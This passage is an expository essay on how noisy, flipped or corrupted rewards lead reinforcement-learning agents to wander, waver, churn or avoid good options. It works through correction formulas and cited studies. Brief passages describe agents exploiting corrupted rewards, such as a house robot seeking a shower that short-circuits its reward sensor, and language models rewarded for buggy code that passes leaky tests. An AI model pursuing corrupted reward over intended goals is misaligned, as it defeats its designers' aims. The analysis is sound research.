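Suppose the designer pays the robot 1 for reaching a goal, which ends the episode, and 0 for every other step. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, use a small test task with the same payments. A flip now turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1, so the average delivered reward is

(1 − 2e) r + e

The shrinking factor is the same as before, but every step now also pays a bonus of e. With a flip rate of 0.1, reaching the goal brings 0.9 on average and every other step brings 0.1. At a discount factor of 0.95, a robot that never reaches the goal collects

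0.1 + 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.95² × 0.1 + … = 0.1 / (1 − 0.95) = 2

Wandering forever is therefore worth more than twice as much as reaching the goal. A robot standing next to the goal does best to turn away, and the better it learns, the more reliably it will do so. The robot would seem indecisive to an observer who knew only the true rewards, because it would approach the goal without entering, but this behaviour is the best response to the rewards it receives.

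A much lower flip rate would have the same effect. Wandering is better than reaching the goal when e/(1 − γ) is greater than 1 − e, or equivalently when e is greater than (1 − γ)/(2 − γ). This threshold is just under 5% at γ = 0.95 and about 1% at γ = 0.99, so wandering becomes the better choice at a lower flip rate for a robot that looks further ahead. A time limit helps only if it is short. At γ = 0.95 and e = 0.1, wandering is already the better choice with twelve steps remaining.

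Whether this behaviour is neurotic-like depends on which reward the observer counts. The robot loses no delivered reward, since it gets as much as it can. But it persistently misses all the true reward for reaching the goal because of what it has learned. The true reward seems the better measure, since it is what the designer wanted, but further training will not correct the behaviour while the feedback stays the same.

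The added bonus causes the trouble. De Asis, Elsayed and He (2026) explain in *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems* that adding a constant to every reward changes the value of every policy by the same amount if the task never ends. But if the task can end, a large enough positive constant makes it best to avoid the end, and a large enough negative one makes it best to finish as quickly as possible.

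They also derive a safe way to shift rewards, which is to treat the constant as if it continued forever after the episode ends. For the wandering robot, this adds 1.9 to the reward for reaching the goal, the discounted value of all the stray rewards it gives up by stopping. Reaching the goal is then worth 0.9 + 1.9 = 2.8, against 2 for wandering. The difference of 0.8 is the true difference of 1 multiplied by 1 − 2e.

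A designer can also avoid the problem by giving a reward of −1 for every ordinary step and +1 at the goal. Flips at a rate of 0.1 shrink these to −0.8 and +0.8 on average, and wandering forever is worth −16. Whether the same faulty link is harmless or ruinous therefore depends on how the designer writes the rewards.

### Correcting the delivered reward

Wang and colleagues remove the effect of flips by replacing each delivered reward with a corrected one. Call the two possible rewards r₊ and r₋. Let e₊ be the probability that a true r₊ arrives as r₋, and e₋ the probability that a true r₋ arrives as r₊. The corrected reward is

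[(1 − e₋) r₊ − e₊ r₋] / (1 − e₊ − e₋) when r₊ arrives, and

[(1 − e₊) r₋ − e₋ r₊] / (1 − e₊ − e₋) when r₋ arrives.

To check that this is unbiased, suppose the true reward is r₊. The first value comes up with probability 1 − e₊ and the second with probability e₊. In their weighted average, the coefficients of r₋ are −e₊(1 − e₊) and +e₊(1 − e₊), which cancel. The coefficients of r₊ add up to (1 − e₊)(1 − e₋) − e₊e₋, which equals 1 − e₊ − e₋, so dividing by the denominator leaves r₊. The same calculation works when the true reward is r₋.

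For rewards of 1 and 0, the formula reduces to a shorter one in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025). The shorter formula subtracts e₋ from the delivered reward, then divides the result by 1 − e₊ − e₋. The subtraction removes the bonus and the division undoes the shrinking. With both rates at 0.1, the wandering robot's rewards of 1 and 0 become 1.125 and −0.125. Reaching the goal now earns 0.9 × 1.125 − 0.1 × 0.125 = 1 on average, and every other step earns 0.1 × 1.125 − 0.9 × 0.125 = 0, so the robot no longer has a reason to wander.

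Wang and colleagues prove that Q-learning with corrected rewards converges on the true optimal values under the usual conditions, but the corrected rewards vary more. As e₊ + e₋ approaches 1, these rewards grow without limit. If rewards of +1 and −1 are each flipped at a rate of 0.45, the corrected rewards are +10 and −10. Their upper bound on the number of samples grows with 1/(1 − e₊ − e₋)², which is about 1.6 when both flip rates are 0.1 and 100 when both are 0.45. Wang and colleagues suggest mixing corrected and uncorrected rewards to reduce the variation, but this brings back some of the bias. For the wandering robot, an equal mixture leaves an average reward of 0.05 per ordinary step, so wandering is worth 1 and the goal 0.95.

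The correction also requires the flip rates, which Wang and colleagues estimate by majority vote when the designer does not know them. For each action in each state, the agent treats the reward it receives most often as the true one and counts how often it receives the others. This works only if the true reward for a given action in a given state is always the same. From its readings, the agent cannot distinguish a dock that gives +1 on 80% of visits and −1 on the rest from a dock that always gives +1 through a link with a flip rate of 0.2. The true reward must also be the one delivered most often, which with two possible rewards requires flip rates below one half. If the flip rates drift, the agent can use only its recent readings so that its estimates keep up.

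Wrong estimates can leave the original problem in place. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), which applies a similar correction to language models, states that estimated rates introduce some bias, and its experiments use a single pair of rates for all prompts. In the wandering example, suppose the designer estimates both flip rates at 0.05 when they are really 0.1. Each ordinary step then still yields an average reward of 0.056, so the robot still wanders, because wandering is worth 1.11 and the goal 0.94. Overestimating the rates is safer in this task because it gives each ordinary step a slightly negative average reward, which encourages the robot to reach the goal sooner.

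### Situations that look alike, and payoffs that change

The robot without a clock gets an average of 11 units from the right dock. If it has to make the same choice on every trip, going right is still best and is worth 9.9. A robot with a clock would go right by day and left by night, for an average of 13 units, worth 11.7. The first robot's behaviour is not neurotic-like just because it is worth 1.8 less, since the working definition compares policies that use the same sensors. With a memory, the robot might recover part of the loss, because getting 16 or 6 units from the right dock shows whether it is day or night. It can't learn this from the left dock, which gives 10 units at any hour.

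Random choice can also be the best policy when different situations look the same to the agent. Suppose a dock worth 11 units lies between two rooms that look identical to a robot, which starts in either with equal probability. It must go east from the west room and west from the east room, and if it goes the wrong way, it hits a wall and stays where it is. A robot that always goes the same way docks immediately half the time and never docks otherwise, so it averages 5.5. One that tosses a coin at every step eventually docks, and averages 10 at γ = 0.9. Its behaviour would look erratic, but no fixed choice would earn more. If it could remember its last move, it could turn round after the first bump and average 10.45.

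When payoffs change, each reward is correct when delivered, but earlier rewards go out of date. The weaker charger makes going right worth 4.5, against 9.0 for going left, so the best policy is now to go left. Protection against noise slows the agent's response to this change. Suppose the robot estimates the right dock's reward by averaging all its readings, and has made 1,000 trips there at 11 units each. After the charger changes, the average stays at 10 or above for another 200 trips. A robot with a constant learning rate of 0.1 needs only two trips to bring its estimate below 10, but it would respond just as quickly to two bad readings from a noisy meter. Choosing well between averaging and a constant rate depends on telling noise from change.

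### Errors tied to a place

Neither averaging nor fast learning can correct for the faulty contact at the left dock, because it gives the same false reading every time. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) modelled such errors in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. Each state has a true reward between 0 and 1 and a corruption function, which turns the true reward into the one the agent observes. In most states the two rewards are equal. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reading. The paper measures an agent by its regret, which is how much less true reward it earns than an agent that knew the environment from the start.

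Their first theorem shows that the problem has no solution without further assumptions. Any environment has a mirror image in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function differs so that every observed reward stays the same. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both environments. Its true rewards in the two add up to 1 at every step, so whatever it gains in one it loses in the other. The worst-case regret of any agent is therefore at least half that of the worst possible agent. The house robot cannot tell whether the shower's reading is false or the shower is fine and the reading it gets for baking cakes is false.

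Everitt and colleagues limit the corruption by assuming that the designer has made certain states safe and that at most q of the others are corrupt. They also assume an easy environment, in which the agent can reach every state, stay in any state, and find high rewards in many places. Even then, an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent can lose almost all the available reward, with a regret of up to 0.96 per step when there are 25 risky states. An agent that treats reward readings only as evidence about the true reward can do just as badly. Both can fail because readings about a state come only from that state, so the agent has no other evidence that a corrupt state's high reading is false.

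The agent can solve this by cross-checking reports if it can learn about a state's reward while it is somewhere else, for instance by asking a person in the kitchen about the shower. Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent can learn all the true rewards if it can observe each state's reward either from a safe state or from more than 2q different states. At most q of those reports can be wrong, so the majority is right. The proof assumes that errors depend on where the agent is when it receives the report, so it doesn't cover a person who is mistaken about the shower and would give the same wrong answer in every room.

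*Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) gives a method for finding corrupt states without outside reports, if their rewards stand out sharply from those of other states. It marks states whose rewards differ from the rest by more than the distance between the states allows. At the fork, the method could wrongly mark an uncorrupted dock, because its reward also stands out from the otherwise unrewarding corridor.

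Real errors may be partly random and partly tied to particular tasks. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines language models trained with automatic tests that wrongly pass some faulty programs. On average the tests could still distinguish correct programs from faulty ones, and the share of wrongly passed programs did not grow during training, as Rad and colleagues' theory predicts. But close to half of the reward given in error went to real bugs, concentrated on a predictable set of tasks, and a single overall flip rate would not show this pattern.

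When the agent cannot cross-check its rewards, Everitt and colleagues have it choose at random. Their quantilising agent, an idea they take from Jessica Taylor, visits every state, lists those whose observed reward is above a threshold, picks one at random and stays there. An agent that seeks the highest observed reward will go straight to a corrupt state that inflates its reward, but a random pick from a long list of high-reward states will probably land on an uncorrupted one. In the easy environments described above, with the best threshold, the agent's regret per step is at most 1 − (1 − √(q/N))², where q is the number of corrupt states and N is the total number of states. This bound is about 0.06 if one state in a thousand is corrupt, and 0.36 if one in 25 is.

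ε-greedy and softmax do not give the same protection as quantilising, because they randomise over actions rather than states. If one action leads to an uncorrupted state and a hundred lead to the same corrupt state, a random action almost always leads to the corrupt one. The quantilising agent counts each state once, so it picks the uncorrupted one half the time.

Everitt and colleagues tried this on a small grid with one corrupt tile, which showed a reward of 1 but was truly worth 0, and one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9. Empty tiles gave 0.1, so high rewards were too scarce for the regret bound to apply. With four goals, Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile, so its observed reward averaged 0.92 but its true reward averaged 0.009. The quantilising agent's true average was between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on the threshold. With only one goal, it was 0.38 at the lowest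 threshold and 0.05 at the highest. Results also varied widely between runs because the agent picks one tile at random and stays there, and even with four goals it picks the corrupt tile one time in five.

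## Erratic and indecisive behaviour

Reward noise averages out over many trips, but a robot has to choose a corridor on each one. If it keeps learning from noisy rewards, its estimates of the corridors' values keep changing, and when two corridors are worth nearly the same, a small change can reverse its choice.

### Estimates that never settle

Suppose the right corridor is worth 1.0 on average and the left 0.9, and every reward carries noise with a standard deviation s of 1. To keep the arithmetic short, treat each trip as a single choice followed by a single reward. With a constant learning rate α, every update mixes the old estimate with the newest reward:

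new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × reward

The noise in the new reward is independent of any error in the old estimate. If V is the variance of the estimate, one update therefore turns it into (1 − α)²V + α²s². The old error shrinks and the new reward adds some more. After many updates these effects balance, and V stays at

V = α s² / (2 − α)

This is above zero for every constant α, so the estimate keeps fluctuating around the correct value however long training lasts. *A Distributional Analysis of Sampling-Based Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) proves, similarly, that Q-learning estimates end up fluctuating in a fixed statistical pattern when every estimate updates at every step. *Constant Stepsize Q-learning* (2024) proves this for an agent that updates one estimate at a time, provided α is small enough.

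At α = 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.23 for each estimate and 0.32 for the difference between them, which is more than three times the true difference of 0.1. If the robot updates both estimates equally often and the noise is normally distributed, the worse corridor looks better about 38% of the time at α = 0.1 and about 16% of the time at α = 0.01. If each round updates both estimates once, the ranking reverses on about 14% of rounds at α = 0.1 and on fewer than 3% at α = 0.01.

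These reversals reduce the robot's reward surprisingly little. Suppose a second robot reports on the other corridor, so that both estimates stay up to date, and the first robot always takes the corridor that currently looks better. At α = 0.1, the first robot loses 0.1 on 38% of its trips, an average of 0.038 per trip. A larger gap between the corridors increases the loss from each mistake but makes mistakes rarer, so a robot looks most erratic when its choice makes little difference. The average loss peaks at about 0.055 per trip, when the gap is about 0.24.

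Without a second robot, a greedy robot learns only about the corridor it enters, so its pattern of switching is different. Suppose it estimates 1.1 for the right corridor and 0.8 for the left. It goes right and updates only the right estimate. It switches to the left corridor when a run of poor rewards lowers the right estimate below 0.8, say to 0.75. The right estimate then stays at 0.75, and the robot returns only if the left estimate drops below that. The estimate for the abandoned corridor is lower after each switch, so the next switch requires a worse run of rewards.

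With greedy choice, then, the robot stays in each corridor for longer and longer instead of switching often. It tends to stay longer in the better corridor, because that corridor's estimate has further to fall, but it can still spend a long time in the worse one. Exploration makes it switch often again, because occasional visits pull the abandoned corridor's estimate towards its true value. A robot that explores may therefore look less settled than one that doesn't, even though it has better information.

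### Wavering with accurate estimates

A robot can also waver when its estimates contain no error at all. Suppose a trainer sends +0.5 when the robot docks on the right and −0.5 when it docks on the left, a gap of 1. A softmax robot with a temperature of 0.25 goes right with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−1/0.25)) = 0.98

If the radio link flips 40% of the signals, the average rewards are multiplied by 1 − 2e = 0.2, and the gap shrinks to 0.2. Even if the robot's estimates match these averages perfectly, it now goes right only 69% of the time. Its choice differs from the previous one on 43% of visits, compared with 3.5% when the link was reliable.

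The same shrinking can cause indecision within a single trip. At the original fork, the docks give 11 and 10 units, with γ = 0.9 and a softmax temperature of 1. In the right corridor, driving on is worth 11 and turning back is worth 0.9 × 9.9, or about 8.9. With reliable rewards, the robot turns back on 11% of its entries to the right corridor and 25% of its entries to the left one, or about 0.18 reversals per trip. If the link flips 40% of the rewards, the docks average 2.2 and 2.0 units, and the robot turns back on 40% and 45% of entries, or about 0.72 reversals per trip. Howard lists several switching faults in simulated navigation agents, but in this example the robot's value estimates are all correct for the rewards delivered.

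This wavering is not neurotic-like by the working definition, because it disappears when the experimenter switches off random choice. A designer who knows the flip rate can also compensate by lowering the temperature. In the trainer example, a temperature of 0.05 brings the frequency of the better choice back to 98%. But a robot this sensitive to its estimates is also sensitive to their errors. At α = 0.1, the random flips alone would make the left dock look better about 10% of the time, even if the robot updated both estimates equally often.

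### Noise mistaken for change

A low learning rate steadies the estimates but, as with the weaker charger, slows the response to a real change. The best learning rate depends on the ratio of the drift variance v, which measures how much the true payoff changes from one trip to the next, to the noise variance s².

When the payoff follows a random walk and both kinds of variation are normally distributed, the Kalman filter gives the best possible estimate. It keeps an estimate of the payoff and a variance w that measures its uncertainty about it. Before each reading it adds v to w, because the payoff may have moved. It then corrects its estimate by a fraction of the surprise, called the Kalman gain:

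K = (w + v) / (w + v + s²)

The gain does the job of a learning rate. After the correction, the uncertainty falls to (1 − K)(w + v). Over many readings the growth and the reduction balance, and the gain settles at

K = ½ [√(q² + 4q) − q], where q = v/s²

With a noise variance of 1 and a drift variance of 0.01, K is about 0.095. If the learner wrongly assumes a drift variance of 1, K is 0.618. A reading 2 units too low then lowers the estimate by 1.24 instead of 0.19, and the variance of the estimation error rises from 0.095 to about 0.45. At this gain, a robot choosing between stable corridors worth 1.0 and 0.9 would rate the worse one higher about 46% of the time.

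Underestimating the drift can increase the error even more. If the drift variance is 1 and the learner takes it to be 0.01, its error variance is about 4.6, compared with 0.62 for a learner with the correct gain. An ordinary Q-learning agent does not estimate either variance, so its designer implicitly assumes a ratio between them when setting α. By the formula above, a constant rate of 0.1 suits a payoff whose drift variance is about 1% of its noise variance.

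A learner could try to estimate the ratio from its rewards. Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity*, point out that noise and volatility both make rewards more variable but affect successive rewards differently. Noise in one reward does not carry over to the next, whereas a real change does. With pure noise, an unusually high reward is usually followed by a lower one, so successive changes in reward have a correlation of −0.5. With pure drift, successive changes are uncorrelated. The difference is easy to miss in a short record, since a correlation estimated from 20 rewards has a standard error of about 0.2.

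Piray and Daw built a model that infers both noise, which they call "stochasticity", and volatility as it goes. It uses many parallel guesses about the two values, with a Kalman filter for each guess. Noise and volatility compete to explain each surprise, so the more the model attributes to one, the less it attributes to the other. Piray and Daw then disabled the model's inference of one value at a time by holding that value small and constant, and ran each version in simulated environments with low or high noise and low or high volatility.

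The intact model learned faster when volatility was high and more slowly when noise was high. The noise-blind version could not attribute surprises to noise, so it treated them as change, and its learning rate rose when the rewards became noisier. In a choice task, it was quick to abandon an option after a loss because it treated the loss as evidence that the world had changed. Wins had less effect because they were less surprising. A robot with the same defect would leave a good dock after one bad reading, then leave the next dock for the same reason.

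The volatility-blind version made the opposite mistake and became rigid. When a payoff really changed, it treated the surprise as noise and lowered its learning rate instead of raising it. A robot like this would attribute the first low readings from the weaker charger to chance. Piray and Daw use the same reasoning to explain why animals are slow to abandon a habit that brought only occasional rewards. The irregular rewards suggest high noise, so a run without any reward is only weak evidence that something has changed.

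They also compare the volatility-blind version with monkeys that had damage to the amygdala, a brain region involved in learning from reward and threat. In one task, the better of two options switched halfway through. The damaged monkeys had more trouble when the rewards had been perfectly predictable than when one option had been rewarded 60% of the time and the other 40%, although the predictable task is normally easier. The model does the same, because a reversal is more surprising after perfectly regular rewards and leads it to overestimate noise by more. Piray and Daw accept that many of the individual results they simulate may have other explanations.

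Studies of people give the model mixed support. Piray and Daw's follow-up, *Computational processes of simultaneous learning of stochasticity* (2024), reports two large experiments in which people distinguished noise from volatility and adjusted their learning in the right directions. But in a study of 70 people by Pulcu and Browning (2025), *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, participants learned faster when volatility rose but did not consistently learn more slowly when noise rose. An otherwise ideal learner behaved similarly when Pulcu and Browning gave it only a coarse representation of noise and volatility. A learner that could not detect noise at all matched the participants less well, so partly confusing the two may be enough to cause over-reaction.

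Piray and Daw suggest that noise-blindness could explain some of the learning differences seen in anxiety. In *The relationship between anxious traits and learning about changes in stochasticity*, McCoy and Lawson (2025) tested this with 80 people and then with another 160. In the first experiment, more anxious participants showed a larger rise in switching after losses when noise was high. In the second, the differences linked to anxiety were in how often people stayed with an option after a win, and they also depended on volatility. In a preprint, *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology*, Fang and Piray (2026) tested 2,532 people and classified 349 as noise-blind and 315 as volatility-blind. The noise-blind group scored higher on anxiety and depression, but by less than a fifth of a standard deviation. Across the whole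 sample, higher scores were associated with a higher learning rate overall but not with a different response to noise. The link with anxiety is therefore weak evidence for the model, although the model's predictions about artificial learners don't depend on that link.

Noise can also mislead an agent about where to explore. Many exploration methods favour options whose value is uncertain. *Not all uncertainty is alike* (Piray, 2026) proves that for a single option with a drifting payoff, the value of exploring rises with volatility and falls with noise. A new reading is informative if the payoff has changed, but the agent learns little from a very noisy reading, even about an option it hardly knows.

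Piray simulated agents choosing among four options that differed mainly in how noisy they were. Over 200 choices, an agent that never explored on purpose lost about 85 units of reward compared with always choosing the best option. Two standard exploration methods did worse. Adding a bonus for uncertainty to each option's estimate lost about 100 units, and Thompson sampling, which picks the option that comes out best in a random draw from the agent's beliefs, lost about 105. A rule that treated noise and volatility separately lost 74. In another simulation, a noise-blind agent explored the noisy options 2.6 times as often as one that inferred both noise and volatility correctly. A noise-blind agent would seem restless, repeatedly checking options that it can learn little about.

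### Policy churn in neural networks

The calculations so far assume that the agent keeps a separate table entry for each action in each state. Most modern agents compute their estimates with a neural network instead, because there are too many states to list. With a network, an update for one state also shifts the estimates for others.

*The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) measured how often a single learning update changes an agent's preferred action. The researchers trained DoubleDQN and R2D2 agents on 15 Atari video games and compared the preferred action before and after an update in states drawn from the agent's stored experience. It changed in about 9% of states per update for DoubleDQN and 6% for R2D2. At DoubleDQN's rate, an agent that makes ten million updates changes its preferred action about a million times in each state, on average. The researchers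 also asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the preferred action in 10% of states. The median answer was 1,000, but roughly one update is enough.

Churn occurs even without reward noise. The DoubleDQN experiments used Atari games, which are nearly deterministic, and the only randomness in the game itself was a short, variable period of inaction at the start. Schaul and colleagues removed other possible causes one at a time. Churn stayed high when the agent trained on data from a fixed policy, and when it learned from the total rewards that actually followed instead of from its own changing estimates. Churn fell sharply when they replaced the deep network with a linear function.

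Their explanation requires both a network in which each update can affect every state and a learning process with a lot of random variation. The variation can come from training on small random samples, large learning rates or noisy targets, so reward noise is one possible source among several. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) adds that unintended changes in the values and the policy feed into each other and can bias later updates.

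Another example from Schaul and colleagues shows that preferences can flip rapidly even in a table with perfect rewards. Suppose two actions are both worth 1, the learning rate is 0.01, and the estimates start at 0 for left and 0.005 for right. If the agent updates them in turn, left rises to 0.010, then right to 0.015, then left to 0.020. The most recently updated action is always ahead, so the greedy choice changes at every update. This might happen to an agent that learns from stored experience of both actions, but not to a purely greedy agent, because it would keep choosing and updating the same action.

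Churn often loses the agent little or no reward. On the game Pong, the greedy action still changed in about 5% of states per update after the agent's score had levelled off at a high value. In a small ball-catching game, most changes late in training occurred in states where several actions were equally good. Under the working definition, this kind of churn is erratic but not neurotic-like.

Changing preferences can even be useful. DoubleDQN normally chooses a random action 1% of the time to explore, but in many games it learned well without this because its changing preferences varied its actions enough. When Schaul and colleagues removed the random choices and also made the agent act on a copy of its network that they updated only occasionally, its performance collapsed in most games. Suppressing every change of preference may therefore remove exploration that the agent needs.

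### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to lower the learning rate over time. With a rate of 1/n on the nth visit, the agent's estimate is the average of all rewards so far. After 1,000 visits to each of the corridors worth 1.0 and 0.9, the worse one would look better only about 1% of the time. Schaul and colleagues also found less churn after convergence in the ball-catching game when they reduced the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0001.

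Smaller learning rates correct errors more slowly. In simulations of Q-learning with 20 states and 10 actions, *From Set Convergence to Pointwise Convergence* (2025) found that larger learning rates removed the initial error sooner but left more variance. *K-Score* (2026) notes that a Kalman filter becomes a plain average when its drift variance is set to zero, but that a drift variance above zero keeps the gain from falling to zero, so the filter keeps responding to change.

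A designer can also vary the learning rate with the quality of the feedback. *Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) tests this on language models learning to solve mathematics problems, using a rate that depends on the strength of the learning signal relative to its noise. These models were at least as accurate as those trained at a fixed rate. But a robot cannot determine from signal strength alone whether a surprising reward came from noise or from a change in the dock.

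Averaging over a longer period gives steadier estimates but includes more out-of-date rewards after a change. A constant learning rate of 0.1 leaves the same variance as a plain average of the latest 19 rewards, and a rate of 0.01 matches an average of 199. An engineer can steady a neural-network agent in a similar way by having it act on an older copy of its network. In Schaul and colleagues' experiments, refreshing the copy every 7,500 updates sometimes reduced performance, even when the agent still made random choices. Refreshing it about every 1,000 updates kept most of the benefit of churn for exploration, so an agent can manage with much less switching than usual.

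A third approach keeps the same estimates but has the robot switch corridors only when the other corridor's estimate is higher by a set margin, such as 0.3. With α = 0.1 and both estimates still updating every round, the robot switches about once in 40 rounds instead of once in seven, but it still spends about 35% of its time in the worse corridor, compared with 38% before. The margin makes the robot much steadier but barely improves its choices, because the estimates are just as noisy.

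Advantage learning lowers the estimates of actions that currently look worse. This widens the gap that noise must overcome to change the greedy choice, and Schaul and colleagues found that it substantially reduced churn.

A margin also makes the robot ignore real improvements that are smaller than the margin. If the estimates became exact while the robot was in the left corridor, it would stay there and lose 0.1 on every trip, because the right corridor is better by less than the margin of 0.3. The designer also has to scale the margin to the delivered rewards. A margin of 0.3 is reasonable for docks whose rewards differ by 1, but if a flip rate of 0.4 shrinks the difference to 0.2, a robot with accurate estimates will never leave the worse dock.

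## Avoidance and fixed habits

A greedy robot learns nothing more about a corridor it has left. In the earlier examples, it came back after a run of low rewards in the other corridor. If the other corridor always gives the same reward, no such run occurs, and the robot may never come back.

### The hot stove effect

An agent that overrates an option keeps choosing it until further rewards bring the estimate down, but an agent that underrates an option stops choosing it and so receives no rewards that could bring the estimate up. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect. Fujikawa (2009), in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, traces the name to Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never again jump on a hot one, or on a cold one.

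Suppose one option gives a reward of +3 or −2 with equal chance, an average of +0.5, and another always gives 0. A greedy learner with a learning rate of 0.5 starts with both estimates at 0 and tries the risky option first. Its estimate for that option can never exceed 3, so one loss brings the estimate to 0.5 at most, and a second loss in a row brings it to −0.75 at most. The sure option's estimate stays at 0, so the learner never tries the risky option again and forgoes an average reward of 0.5 on every later choice.

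Half of all such learners quit after their first try, and the average is about 2.7 tries. Two losses in a row are always enough to make the learner quit, and a fair coin takes six tosses on average to land tails twice in a row, so the average can be at most six tries. It is lower because a single loss is enough whenever the estimate is below 2.

A lower learning rate only delays the learner's abandonment of the better option. If the learner starts at the correct estimate of 0.5 and has a learning rate of 0.1, nine losses in a row will make it abandon that option, and the first such run takes 1,022 tries on average. A series of mostly losses with a few wins usually has the same effect sooner. Averaging all payoffs equally helps more, because each new payoff counts for less as the record grows. But the learner still has about a 75% chance of abandoning the better option at some point, mostly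 in the first few tries.

Partial avoidance can also produce the effect. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers a learner that samples an option twice, then takes ten more samples if the first two average above zero and only one more if they don't. The payoffs have a true average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A first average of +1 shrinks to an expected 1/6 after ten more samples, but a first average of −1 shrinks only to −2/3 after one more. Across many learners, the final averages have a mean of −0.141, and 59% are below zero. Noisier payoffs make the bias larger.

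Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove a similar result for greedy choice, ε-greedy and several other common rules. For example, suppose two options each pay 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, and a learner tries each once, then tries the better-looking one again (the first, if they tie). The learner's average for the first option has an expected value of 0.4375 instead of 0.5. The proof applies when the analyst chooses both the option and the time of measurement in advance. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) points out that the bias can be positive if the analyst looks at whichever option came out best, or stops when the results look good. A robot may therefore overrate the corridor it prefers and underrate the ones it avoids.

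The effect partly persists even in the Bayesian learners Denrell also analyses, which start with a correct picture of how good options tend to be and weigh each sample properly. Their beliefs are right on average, but when low beliefs lead to fewer samples, most of these learners end up with a belief below that average. A learner with a low belief rarely revises it upward because it takes few further samples, while a high first belief leads to many more samples, which may lower it.

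Evidence from people is mixed. Fujikawa had 42 students choose 400 times between a button that gave 4 points 80% of the time and a button that always gave 3. The students saw only the result of the button they pressed. They chose the risky button, which had the higher average, 48% of the time, compared with 63% in an earlier study with the same rewards. Fujikawa attributes the lower figure to the hot stove effect. This is plausible, but the two figures come from separate studies, and no group in Fujikawa's experiment saw what the other button would have given.

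Agents built on language models can also commit early. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had three models, including GPT-4 and GPT-5, delegate 50 arithmetic questions to either of two helpers, one correct 60% of the time and the other 50%. In many of the 30 runs, a model settled on one helper, sometimes the worse one, within the first few rounds and kept using it. The mistake was settling after a handful of questions and not checking again. Picking the worse helper is understandable, because even after 25 questions each, the difference between their observed success rates has a standard deviation of 0.14, which is more than the true difference of 0.1.

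### The boring areas trap

A greedy agent is more likely to leave an option whose rewards vary a lot than one whose rewards hardly vary, so over time it drifts towards steady options, even poor ones. *Adaptive Symmetric Reward Noising for Reinforcement Learning* (Vivanti, Sohlberg-Baris and colleagues, 2019) calls this the boring areas trap, where a boring area is a state or action whose rewards are low on average and vary little.

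Vivanti and colleagues' simplest test is a game with two arms. The right arm gives an average reward of 1 with a standard deviation of 2.5, and the left arm always gives 0. If each pull counts on its own, then with a learning rate of 0.05 the agent's estimate of the right arm's value fluctuates around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.4. Eventually a run of bad rewards takes the estimate below 0, and the agent switches to the left arm. To return, it would need what they call a complementary error, a run of bad rewards that makes the left arm look worse than it is. This cannot happen because the left arm's reward never varies.

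All 100 Q-learning agents began by preferring the right arm, and all ended up pulling the left. They explored at random, but less and less as training went on. In another test, the researchers made the left arm's rewards vary slightly, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and switched exploration off. One agent left the better arm at round 40 and did not return until round 320. In a further test, where the rewards of both arms varied about equally, all 50 agents were choosing the better arm after 10,000 rounds.

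The update rule that Vivanti and colleagues print is hard to reconcile with the failures reported in the main test, because it adds future reward discounted at γ = 0.95. Under that rule, the right arm is worth 20, and its estimate fluctuates by only about 1.8. Each pull of the left arm lowers a positive left estimate by 0.25% until the right arm looks better again. The agent could get stuck permanently only if the right estimate fell below 0, which would almost never happen. The reported failures make more sense if each pull was a complete episode with no future reward to add.

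The proposed cure is to make the steady rewards noisier. The method first estimates how much rewards vary in different parts of the task. If the largest standard deviation is S_max and an area's own is S, it adds random noise to that area's rewards with a standard deviation of

√(S_max² − S²)

This change adds noise of 2.5 to the left arm of the two-armed game and none to the right. The noise averages zero, so the better arm stays better, but the left arm can now have bad runs too. With the added noise, most of the 100 agents ended up on the right arm. The idea came from an experiment in which a little reward noise improved people's choices and a lot of it made their choices worse.

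Vivanti and colleagues also trained a simulated car to drive through a suburb from camera images, using a deep Q-network, a neural-network form of Q-learning. After 1,000 games of ordinary training, the car with equalised noise consistently drove for longer than the one without it. Adding the same small noise everywhere made driving worse. These results are encouraging, but the evidence is limited. The researchers appear to have compared one training run per method, and they measured the longest drive in the last 20 games rather than a typical one. The method also needs an initial period that covers the task well, and it assumes that the task does not change afterwards.

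The paper gives a second reason for the drift. A network that predicts value makes smaller errors where rewards vary little, so training it to reduce its errors might favour estimates that lead the agent to boring areas. This argument is weaker because standard Q-learning fits the estimates to the agent's past experience and does not adjust them to influence what the agent experiences next. The two-armed test confirms that errors are smaller on the steady arm, but Vivanti and colleagues acknowledge that these errors could not affect the policy there.

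### Habits that outlast their reward

Unreliable reward can also keep an agent doing something for too long. Animals are slow to drop a habit that was rewarded only occasionally. Psychologists call this the partial reinforcement extinction effect, where extinction is the gradual loss of a learned response after the reward stops. Animals in an extinction test get no reward, unlike Maier's fixated rats, which still got food on half their jumps.

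In *Working Memory and Reinforcement Schedule Jointly Determine Reinforcement Learning in Children*, children who received a reward for every correct response followed the rule on 75% of trials during training and 51% after the rewards stopped. Children who received only occasional rewards went from 66% to 59%, so they had learned the rule less well but kept to it longer.

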